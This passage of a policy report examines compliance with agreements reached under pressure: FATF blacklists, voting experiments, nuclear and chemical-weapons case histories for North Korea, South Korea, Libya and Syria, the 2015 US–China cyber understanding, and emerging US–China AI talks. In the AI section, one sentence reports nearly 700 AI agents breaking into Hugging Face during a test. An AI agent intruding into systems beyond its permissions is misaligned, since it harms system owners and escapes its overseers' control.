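The FATF periodically reviews countries' laws and publishes two lists of those that fall short, usually called the blacklist (the worst cases) and the greylist (less serious ones). A country can get off a list by reforming and can return to it if it backslides, so the lists, unlike the promise of EU membership, still provide leverage after a government has accepted the standards.

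The lists may work through banks more than through governments. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks and investors treat a listing as a sign that a country is risky. They may then restrict its access to capital, which gives its government a reason to change the law. She expects this to work when the body doing the rating is credible and the country has to compete for capital. This would make the threat unusually durable, because banks avoid risky countries in their own interest, even if foreign governments lose interest in the issue.

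In a preliminary paper, *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) report results that cast doubt on whether market reactions account for the FATF's influence. Weak market reactions would not rule out market pressure, however, because a government that fears losing capital may reform before investors have reason to leave, as with Miller's nuclear sanctions. A study of capital flows would then find little effect. Governments might also reform to avoid embarrassment or to keep good relations with the states behind the list. These explanations would be hard to separate without evidence of what officials expected at the time.

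Laws adopted to satisfy the FATF can be ignored in practice, as some of the EU's employment rules were. Allred and colleagues compared the FATF's ratings of national law with what providers did. For two of the three relevant recommendations, the ratings did not significantly predict compliance. For the third, which deals directly with company ownership, they explained less than 4% of the variation between firms. The 2022 paper's own index of financial laws was more closely related to compliance, explaining about 17% of the variation between jurisdictions. The gap between the two figures is smaller than it looks, because the jurisdiction figure averages over many firms and so removes some of the noise, but both leave most of the variation unexplained.

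The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 requests. Since the first round, the FATF had revised its standards and begun to distinguish between having a law and making it work. The share of providers that demanded no identification still rose slightly, from 8.7% to 10%, while full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6% and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. If a refusal counts as success, the success rate was about 20% in both rounds. The two pools of firms differed, so the safest conclusion is that a decade of new rules brought no visible improvement.

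Some of the new rules were easy to satisfy on paper. Britain created a public register of company owners but did not require proof of identity, and one entry named Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven. The FATF's president complained in 2021 that most banks and companies took a "tick-box approach" to the rules.

States that are not under pressure also pass laws for show. *The Regulation of Illicit Financial Flows (RIFF) dataset* (2024) reports a common criticism of the OECD and the FATF, that their wealthy members impose burdensome measures on small islands and poorer countries without fully adopting them at home. The experiment supports this criticism for shell companies. No comparable outsider could threaten the United States or Britain with exclusion from the financial system, so their governments had less to fear from lax enforcement than the Bahamas did.

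### Chosen and imposed rules in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test the narrower question of whether people follow a rule less because someone else chose it, when the rule and its penalty are the same. *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, reports such an experiment with students.

The students played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. Suppose each earns 50 if both cooperate and 40 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator earns 60 and leaves the other with 10. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. A fine of 12 for defecting against a cooperator reduces the defector's earnings to 48, so a player who expects the other to cooperate now does better by cooperating, though defecting is still better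 against a defector.

After some rounds, the students voted on whether to introduce such a fine. The computer then determined at random whether their votes would count. If they counted, the majority decided; otherwise, the computer chose at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether the fine applied and whether it had been decided by their vote or by the computer, and then continued playing.

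Groups that vote for a fine may contain more cooperative people. To deal with this selection effect, the researchers ignored some of the votes and let a computer decide instead. They knew how everyone had voted, so they could compare students who voted for the fine and got it by majority with students who voted for it and got it from the computer.

The fine increased cooperation even when it was imposed on the students, but its effect was about 40% larger when they had chosen it. For example, if an imposed fine raised cooperation by 25 percentage points, the same fine would raise it by 35 points if the students had chosen it.

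A later study suggests that a rule does not always work better when people choose it themselves. Dal Bó, Foster and Kenju Kamei, in *The Democracy Effect* (2019), analysed the original data with a simpler method and again found that the chosen rule worked better. They then ran a new experiment in which students performed a task and nobody's earnings depended on anyone else's effort, and it made no difference whether the students had chosen the policy.

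One plausible explanation is that a vote changes what people expect of each other. A student who sees that the majority wanted the fine has reason to expect others to cooperate, which makes cooperation more attractive in the prisoner's dilemma. The information is useless where others' behaviour does not affect earnings. This is only an inference, because the two experiments differed in other ways. If it is right, imposed rules are weaker mainly because people learn less from them about what others intend. Pressure weakens screening among treaty members in the same way.

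### Whether citizens feel bound

A government may also find a treaty easier to break if its citizens think foreigners forced the country to join. Researchers can study this in survey experiments by giving randomly chosen groups different information about the same policy and comparing their opinions.

Experiments show that a legal commitment can move public opinion toward or away from compliance. Geoffrey Wallace's *International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (2013) found that information about international law could reduce Americans' support for torture. Kevin Cope and Charles Crabtree's *A Nationalist Backlash to International Refugee Law* (2020) found that reminding people in Turkey of the country's legal obligations made them less supportive of hosting refugees.

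Neither experiment varied why the state had joined, so neither shows whether people feel less bound by a commitment made under foreign pressure. The Turkish result makes that plausible, since resentment of outside rules should be stronger when outsiders forced the country to accept them. Researchers could test this directly by describing the same treaty to all respondents, telling some that their government had joined freely and others that it had joined to avoid sanctions, and asking whether it should comply. They would also have to tell respondents whether the sanctions could return, because otherwise the answers might reflect the risk of punishment rather than how the country joined.

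### From firms and students to governments

The shell-company experiment applies most directly to treaties that governments can keep only by controlling private firms. It shows how far a country's laws can differ from what its firms do, and gives outsiders a way to measure the difference without relying on official reports. Its emails are less informative about governments, because a provider risks little by ignoring a stranger's warning about the FATF, while a finance minister who ignores a warning from the FATF itself may see the country blacklisted.

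The students in the laboratory faced small stakes, and the rule came from a computer with no interests of its own. A government that yields to a threat knows who made it and may want revenge or fear further demands, which could make compliance with an imposed treaty weaker than the laboratory result suggests. But governments also have lawyers, budgets and officials who go on applying a rule long after the people who accepted it have left, and a game that lasts about an hour has nothing similar. It is hard to say which influence is stronger, so the 40% figure should not serve as an estimate for states.

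The part about expectations probably applies better to states, because governments also care whether others will cooperate. If their rivals joined a treaty under threat, governments have to get from inspections the reassurance they would have had if those rivals had joined freely.

Survey answers are the weakest guide, since respondents can favour breaking a treaty without facing any of the consequences. Officials see more of those consequences and may judge differently. Public resentment matters only where it can affect a government's hold on power, so even a clear result from a democracy would be weak evidence of how an autocracy treats a commitment it made under pressure.

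## Five case histories of agreements reached under pressure

A case history can trace a single government from the first threat or offer to what it did decades later, which an experiment cannot do. This section covers North Korea, South Korea, Libya, Syria and China because all five governments accepted limits after outsiders had threatened them or offered them something. The selection ignores what they did afterwards, to avoid calling a government reluctant because it later cheated.

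The five cases are still not a representative sample. Historians and officials write most about agreements that ran into trouble, so a reluctant state that joined quietly and complied for fifty years is easy to overlook.

### North Korea and the promised reactors

North Korea considered the Non-Proliferation Treaty unequal and stayed out of it through the 1970s. It also wanted nuclear power, partly because South Korea had it. After the United States pressed Moscow to act, the Soviet Union offered North Korea four power reactors on condition that it join the treaty, according to *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026). North Korea joined in December 1985. Soviet officials hoped international inspection would follow.

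North Korea took more than six years after joining the NPT to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force. The agreement was due by mid-1987 but did not take effect until April 1992. North Korea said the delay was due to the threat from American nuclear weapons in South Korea (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The Soviet reactors it was to receive as a reward for joining also never materialised, as Fischer (1997) notes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*. A Russian deputy foreign minister eventually threatened to end nuclear cooperation, arms sales and oil supplies unless North Korea complied. The historian Sergey Radchenko, whom Peh and Park quote, thinks that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, was not opposed to inspections in principle but wanted as much as possible in return for them.

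In May 1992 North Korea declared its nuclear material. It showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated all the plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors could check this because one form of plutonium slowly decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the proportion of americium in a sample shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. Samples from the reprocessing plant gave several dates, and the analysts concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991.

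The amount of missing plutonium is less certain. Peh and Park cite agency officials' estimate of 7 to 14 kilograms, which might be enough for one or two bombs. Fischer, who wrote the agency's history, says only further investigation could have shown whether the amount was grams or kilograms. All three operations took place while the safeguards agreement was overdue. If inspectors had arrived on time, they might not have prevented the operations, but North Korea would have had to carry them out in front of the inspectors or build another plant in secret.

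American satellite images showed two undeclared buildings camouflaged with newly planted trees. The buildings were of a type used to store nuclear waste, which could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had made. North Korea refused access, saying that the buildings were military. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, and in March North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended its withdrawal one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

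The dispute worsened in May 1994, when North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel so hastily that inspectors could no longer reconstruct the reactor's history. The United States proposed sanctions, which North Korea said would mean war. American officials also considered bombing the nuclear sites. Former President Jimmy Carter then travelled to Pyongyang, and his visit made a deal possible.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea promised to freeze its reactors and reprocessing plant and eventually dismantle them. The United States promised to arrange for two power reactors, worth about $4 billion, and for deliveries of heavy oil until the reactors were running. North Korea would not have to admit inspectors to the suspected waste sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer put at five to seven years away at the earliest. American critics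 complained that North Korea was being paid to stop doing something it had already promised not to do.

The freeze was nevertheless valuable. A larger reactor, due for completion in 1995, could have produced enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year. If it had opened on time and run at full capacity for six years, it would have produced enough for 30 to 60. Those assumptions are generous to North Korean engineering, but even a much smaller output would have changed the region's security.

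Neither side fully kept the bargain. The target for completing the power reactors was 2003, but builders poured the first concrete for one only in August 2002, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. That October the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The international consortium supplying the oil stopped deliveries. In December North Korea cut the agency's seals and expelled its inspectors. It declared its withdrawal from the treaty effective in January 2003 without giving another full three months' notice.

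North Korea's penalty for leaving the NPT was slight at first. Ford, in *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal*, writes that China kept the United Nations Security Council from acting until North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Ford is a former American official and a harsh critic of China, but the IAEA's chronology also records only an expression of "concern" from the Council in 2003. Heavy sanctions after the test did not reverse the programme. In November 2026, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, in The Korea Times, reported the IAEA's finding that North Korea had extended its original enrichment plant again. Inspectors have had no access to the country since 2009.

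Peh and Park think it is wrong to call this a failure of the treaty. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish a state. They are meant to detect violations and give governments credible evidence to act on, and in 1993 the Security Council based its demand for compliance on the agency's findings. This defence is reasonable for the inspectors' work in 1992 but less convincing for the rest of the period. American intelligence had spotted suspicious facilities before the inspectors arrived, and the agency did not discover the enrichment programme. Peh and Park blame the second failure on the Agreed Framework, which restricted inspectors to the frozen sites.

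Detection also deters a government only if it expects to lose something when caught. North Korea had never received the Soviet reactors, and its exposure in 1992 led, after a dangerous confrontation, to an offer of new ones. The high chance of detection gave it little reason to comply because it could expect to lose little, and sometimes to gain, from being caught.

### South Korea and the American alliance

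South Korea's experience differed largely because its main protector was also the state demanding compliance. South Korea signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but did not ratify it. In 1971 the United States withdrew one of its two army divisions from the country, about 20,000 soldiers, over the objections of President Park Chung-hee. Park began a secret nuclear weapons programme around this time. His government negotiated with France to buy a reprocessing plant that could have separated plutonium for bombs.

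In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada and the United States became more cautious about their nuclear exports, and American diplomats soon concluded that South Korea was in the early stages of a weapons programme. Canada made ratification of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition of selling South Korea a power reactor. The United States also pressed South Korea to ratify, and it did so in April 1975.

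Park's government continued the programme after ratification and still sought the French plant, which it could legally own under the treaty if inspectors had access. American officials, who had earlier demanded that South Korea join the treaty, therefore demanded that it cancel the purchase. They warned that South Korea could otherwise lose American loans for its next power reactor and damage the alliance. South Korea gave up the plant in early 1976. In *The Two Koreas* (1997), the journalist Don Oberdorfer writes that Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, repeated the warning that May. Rumsfeld told his South Korean counterpart that the United States would review its entire relationship with the country if it insisted on building nuclear weapons.

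This threat met the incentive condition much better than the Soviet offer to North Korea. It applied to the weapons programme as well as to staying outside the treaty, and the Americans could carry it out at any time. They could also detect much of what South Korea was doing, because South Korea needed equipment from American allies. Alexander Lanoszka argues in *Atomic Assurance* (2018) that American economic and technological leverage mattered more than threats to withdraw troops. Threatening to withdraw them was awkward in any case, because Park had wanted the bomb out of fear that South Korea would be left undefended.

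The next change in leverage, in 1977, showed this difficulty. President Carter announced that he would withdraw the remaining American ground troops, and South Korean officials hinted that they might reconsider nuclear weapons. Some research that could have supported a weapons programme continued, though historians disagree about how serious this work was. Carter suspended the withdrawal in 1979, and Park's intelligence chief assassinated him later that year. General Chun Doo-hwan, who led a coup that December and became president in 1980, shut down the rest of the programme while seeking American support for his new government.

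South Korea's later record was good but not perfect. In 2004, after accepting the wider inspections of the Additional Protocol, it disclosed experiments it should have reported years earlier. In the main ones, according to an IAEA report that November, scientists separated less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and in 2000 used lasers to enrich about 200 milligrams of uranium, some of it to 77%. The quantities were far too small for a weapon. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

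Williams and Wolfsthal (2005), in *The NPT at 35*, credit the Additional Protocol with revealing these activities. The agency's board expressed serious concern but did not refer South Korea to the Security Council, although it had referred North Korea. The small quantities and South Korea's cooperation justify much of that difference. South Korea's friendly relations with powerful board members probably helped too, which would fit Kaplow's finding that governments enforce non-proliferation selectively.

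Both Koreas joined reluctantly and faced each other across the same border. South Korea had American troops on its soil and an economy that depended on exports and foreign loans, while North Korea's main protector collapsed six years after North Korea joined. The contrast is consistent with the incentive condition, but the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of leverage.

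### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Libya and Syria both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty it makes no exception for major powers. Members must destroy any stockpiles and production plants they own.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. A new member has 30 days to declare its weapons, production plants and related sites. Inspectors check the declaration against what they find on site and watch the destruction of weapons and production plants. They also make routine visits to commercial chemical plants, because many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary uses. Chlorine is the hardest case because factories and waterworks use it in large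 quantities. A government can own it legally, but using it as a weapon violates the convention.

This system is good at confirming the destruction of declared weapons but much less good at finding hidden ones. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters vote. But no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear revealing their intelligence sources, being wrong in public or provoking a demand in return. The Council can refer especially serious violations to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response.

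### Libya gives up its weapons

Libya continued its secret nuclear weapons programme for years after it ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By 2003 its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, wanted relief from sanctions, some of them imposed over the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland. Libya began secret talks with Britain and the United States about its weapons in March 2003, as the invasion of Iraq approached. In October, Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for Libyan centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes.

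Analysts disagree about why Libya gave up its weapons programs. Some think it feared being invaded next, after Iraq. In *Who "Won" Libya?* (2005), Bruce Jentleson and Christopher Whytock argue that threats alone do not explain the decision, because Libya had already offered to discuss its chemical weapons in 1999 and its economy badly needed foreign investment. They think the diplomacy succeeded because the United States and Britain asked Libya to change its policies rather than its government, and offered benefits in return for its concessions. The long history of sanctions supports this view, although the timing of the final talks makes it hard to dismiss the war as an influence.

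Libya's compliance on nuclear weapons was quick and easy to check. It opened its sites to inspectors, and American aircraft flew sensitive equipment out of the country in early 2004. Williams and Wolfsthal note that Libya's disclosures exposed the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had sold nuclear technology. The United States lifted most of its economic sanctions on Libya in 2004 and removed the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2006.

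Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 2004 and declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent, a liquid that burns the skin and lungs. Within weeks, it crushed more than 3,000 empty bombs, but it obtained several extensions for destroying the mustard agent and started only in 2010. It had destroyed about half when equipment trouble and then the uprising against Gaddafi stopped the work in February 2011.

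After Gaddafi fell, the new authorities told the OPCW about weapons that his government had never declared. Inspectors confirmed in January 2012 that these included several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard agent. Inspectors had worked in the country for seven years without finding them. The hidden stock was small compared with the declared one, but it was ready to use, whereas Libya had stored the declared agent in bulk. Libya finished destroying its mustard agent in 2014, and in 2016 ships took its remaining chemical weapons ingredients to Germany to be destroyed.

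Libya had not declared the shells, so it was violating the convention during the years when Western governments described it as a model of disarmament. Gaddafi may have deliberately kept them in reserve, or officials may have left them out of the declaration for some other reason. Sanctions relief did not depend on proof that the declaration was complete, and inspectors could not have given such proof.

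Libya also resented how its partners kept their side of the bargain. In November 2009 it held up a shipment to Russia of spent reactor fuel containing about five kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Leaked American diplomatic cables show that Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam complained to the American ambassador that Libya had not received the benefits it expected. The fuel left a month later. The nuclear material still on its territory had given Libya some leverage, which it would lose once it had complied fully.

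In March 2011 NATO aircraft began bombing Gaddafi's forces to protect civilians, and rebels killed him that October. Within days of the first strikes, North Korea's foreign ministry said Libya's disarmament had been a trick to make the country easier to attack. NATO intervened because of the uprising, not the 2003 agreement, and a small Libyan arsenal might not have deterred it. Even so, other governments under pressure to disarm now have reason to doubt promises about how outsiders will treat them afterwards.

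### Syria joins under threat of attack

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the number killed range from 1,144 to 1,466, according to Arab News' *Syria destroys chemical weapons for first time since 2014*. The United States threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. President Bashar al-Assad's government agreed under pressure from both countries, according to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*. Syria acceded to the Chemical Weapons Convention on 14 September. The threat of force raised the question of whether the accession was valid under the law of treaties, but Syria did not claim that it was void.

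The first stage went surprisingly well given the civil war. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, and other states destroyed them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) confirms that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities. Hardly any of this would have happened in 2013 and 2014 without the agreement, so the treaty effect was large.

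But the declaration was incomplete. From 2014 a team of OPCW experts raised 26 problems with it, and by April 2026 Syria had resolved only seven. The other 19 concerned potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified chemical agents and munitions.

Chemical attacks also continued. International investigators attributed several chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 to government forces. They also blamed the government for sarin attacks on the towns of Latamenah in March 2017 and Khan Shaykhun that April, the second of which killed more than 80 people. Syria and Russia denied that the government was responsible. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base after the Khan Shaykhun attack. It struck again in 2018, with Britain and France, after an attack on the town of Douma.

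The leverage of 2013 had worked best on tasks that outsiders could see. Outsiders could count containers at a port, and the threat of strikes remained plausible while the chemicals were leaving. Once the declared stock had gone, the United States turned to the armed group Islamic State, and Russia sent its air force to fight for Assad in 2015. In November 2017, Russia used its veto to end the joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW that had identified those responsible for attacks. OPCW members responded in 2018 by giving their own organisation the task of identifying those responsible, over Russian objections.

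In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind the March 2017 attacks, declare all its remaining chemical weapons, and resolve the outstanding problems. Syria did none of this. In April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of its rights, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. These included its right to vote. Newsday notes that no member had been sanctioned this way before. The penalty was mild for a government already under heavy sanctions and fighting for survival, and it produced no visible change.

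Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW held that Syria's obligations survived the change of government, and the new authorities accepted them. In *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025), the OPCW's Executive Council contrasted the new relationship with "more than 11 years of obstruction" by the old regime. Information available to the OPCW suggests that over 100 sites may have had a role in the chemical weapons programme, in addition to the 26 that Assad's government had declared. By April 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations, and Syria had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents.

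The search remained difficult even with a willing government. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo before inspectors could examine them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation. Inspectors left the country in March 2026 because of threats to their safety. Syria's ambassador to the United Nations also complained that Israeli air strikes had at times halted the work.

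In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* reports that they included bombs matching those used at Latamenah and Khan Shaykhun, and rockets of the type used in Ghouta. The rockets are especially significant because the Ghouta attack led Syria to join. In June, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, Syria added a production facility, two storage facilities and munitions to its declaration. Inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August.

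Russia still disputes the case against Assad. The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026) quotes Russia's ambassador as expressing "reasonable doubts" about findings that implicated the former government. A new government also has political reasons to blame its predecessor. However, the OPCW reached its conclusions about the attacks while Assad was in power, and its inspectors examined the newly found weapons.

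The members restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026. They had originally said they would do so only after Syria completed everything the Council had demanded in 2020. OPCW's *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) relaxed that rule by letting the Council consider "any progress made", and said the decision set no precedent. The work was still unfinished in October, when Syria and the OPCW were discussing how to resolve the remaining problems. In early November inspectors identified more equipment that had probably served to make or use chemical weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

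Relaxing the rule for a cooperating government was sensible, but it gave up some leverage before the search was complete. The EU did much the same when it released Poland's funds based on a reform plan.

### The US–China understanding on cyber-espionage

The last case is a political understanding rather than a treaty. American officials had complained for years that Chinese military hackers stole designs and business plans from American companies and passed them to Chinese competitors. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with this kind of theft. In April 2015 President Barack Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on people and firms that profited from it, and by late August newspapers were reporting that his officials had prepared a list of Chinese targets.

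President Xi Jinping was due in Washington in September, and sanctions would have embarrassed him. He sent a senior security official to negotiate. On 25 September Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover spying for national security. It set up a hotline and regular meetings between ministers but did not provide for inspections.

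Both governments had to rely on their intelligence agencies and on private security companies to judge compliance. These agencies and companies can often detect an intrusion and sometimes trace it to a group of hackers, but it is much harder to show why the group stole a file. Hackers who take the design of a jet engine may be spying for an air force, which the understanding permits, or for an aircraft manufacturer, which it forbids.

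The most widely cited measurement is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye, which examined 262 intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it linked to China. The number of networks under active attack fell from several dozen a month to fewer than ten. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that Chinese groups had tried to break into several American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the announcement. Some violations therefore seem to have continued, although a large organisation can take more than three weeks to change what it does.

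The hacking that FireEye could detect did fall, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the understanding, and most of it came before the understanding too. FireEye suggested several causes, including American charges and threats, public exposure of the hackers, and Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, which brought their cyber operations under tighter control. Xi had his own reasons for tightening control, since officers who sold stolen secrets for private profit were a problem for his campaign against corruption.

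The hackers may also have become harder to detect. Responsibility for much of the spying moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were generally more skilful. If they carried out fewer but quieter intrusions, a security company's count would fall by more than the actual number. FireEye described the remaining operations as more focused.

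American accusations resumed within a few years. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the understanding allowed. The next month the United States charged two Chinese men with belonging to a group that had stolen data from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies. Britain also accused China of breaking its commitments. Part of the group's campaign had begun by 2014, which suggests some commercial spying continued throughout the apparent lull. China denied the charges and accused the United States of extensive spying of its own.

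By then the 2015 threat was much weaker. The United States began placing large tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, partly because of alleged technology theft, and relations had worsened over many other issues. China had less to gain from restraint if it expected penalties anyway. This fits the incentive condition, but the timing is too uncertain to establish that the weaker threat was the cause, since some of the spying that American officials complained of happened before the tariffs.

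### Comparing the cases

| Agreement | Pressure or reward | Means of checking | Compliance | After leverage changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1985 | Soviet pressure; offer of reactors | IAEA inspections, delayed until 1992; American intelligence | Secretly separated plutonium, then froze production from 1994 to 2002 | Left the treaty after oil deliveries stopped; tested a bomb in 2006 |
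| South Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1975 | Threats to nuclear trade, loans and the alliance | IAEA inspections; American intelligence; suppliers | Gave up its weapons programme; failed to report small experiments | Showed renewed interest in weapons when Carter planned to withdraw troops |
| Libya, renunciation in 2003 and Chemical Weapons Convention, 2004 | Sanctions and fear of attack; offer of normal relations | IAEA and OPCW inspections; American and British teams | Gave up its nuclear programme; hid some chemical shells | Delayed a uranium shipment when rewards disappointed it; a new government revealed the shells |
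| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention, 2013 | Threat of American strikes; Russian pressure | OPCW inspections and investigations | Gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals; hid weapons and, investigators found, used them | Obstructed inspectors under Russian protection; a new government cooperated |
| China, cyber-espionage understanding, 2015 | Threat of sanctions | Intelligence agencies and private companies | Detected intrusions fell, mostly before the agreement | The United States accused it of violations as relations worsened |

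None of the five governments entirely ignored what it had promised, but all five were either caught in violations or credibly accused of them. The cases suggest that commitments made under pressure have some value, but that joining a treaty does not guarantee continued compliance. In Syria, for example, the agreement removed most of a large arsenal but did not prevent later sarin attacks.

These five cases cannot show whether pressured members violate treaties more often than willing ones, because they include no willing members for comparison. They also cannot isolate the effect of leverage. In Libya and Syria the decisive change was the fall of a government, which altered both what the state wanted and what outsiders could do to it. North Korea lost its Soviet protector and much of its trade at about the same time. Each history could support the view that enforcement drives compliance,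 and almost as easily the view that security fears or the character of governments matter more.

Libya and Syria both hid weapons from inspectors who worked there for years, and the full extent of the violations began to emerge only after rebels had overthrown the governments responsible. Other reluctant members may have done the same, under governments that are still in power. If so, the records of pressured states overstate their compliance, and more case histories drawn from the same kind of evidence would not correct the error.

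## AI agreements that need reluctant states to join

As of the end of 2026, no treaty limits the capability of AI systems that states or companies may build. The United States and China, home to most of the leading developers, have agreed only to hold talks and to warn each other of accidents. Several proposals go much further, and nearly all need some reluctant states to join.

### Talks between the United States and China

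The US and Chinese governments held the first round of their current AI talks in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington soon afterwards, and both governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a separate channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. In its text, the US government uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises another exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government promises it in November.

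InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House did not say when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own large AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. He suggests a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in the other country. The worry is realistic, since nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026.

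A government whose company has caused an accident may prefer to say nothing, and the other government may never find out. But silence is dangerous if the other government mistakes the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliates. Both governments therefore have some reason to use the reporting channel even without a penalty for silence, at least for accidents that the other side is bound to notice.

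Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said in a speech on 10 November that he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The next round was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result.

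Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the governments left this out of every written statement they released after the meeting. In its account, China said only that AI should stay under human control and mentioned no military limits. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. It also describes a narrower understanding from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi agreed that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed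 to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new promise.

The dialogue, the channel and the Shenzhen understanding are political commitments, like the 2015 understanding on cyber-espionage, so neither state would break a treaty by abandoning them. Any leverage comes from the wider trade package, which includes tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. A government that left the AI talks might put those cuts at risk, but a quarrel over soybeans or tariffs could also end the talks. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

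### Treaties and technology deals

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty open to states in several regions. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members, and binds only the states that ratify it. The United States is unlikely to do so while Trump is in office because he opposes international regulation.

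The convention requires governments to make sure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It excludes national defence, lets members exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on unreleased systems. Members may choose how to apply its principles to private companies. These exemptions make the convention easy to join, but they cover much of what an agreement on dangerous AI would have to regulate. It is a shallow treaty in Downs and colleagues' sense, so good compliance with it would mean little. China took no part in negotiating it.

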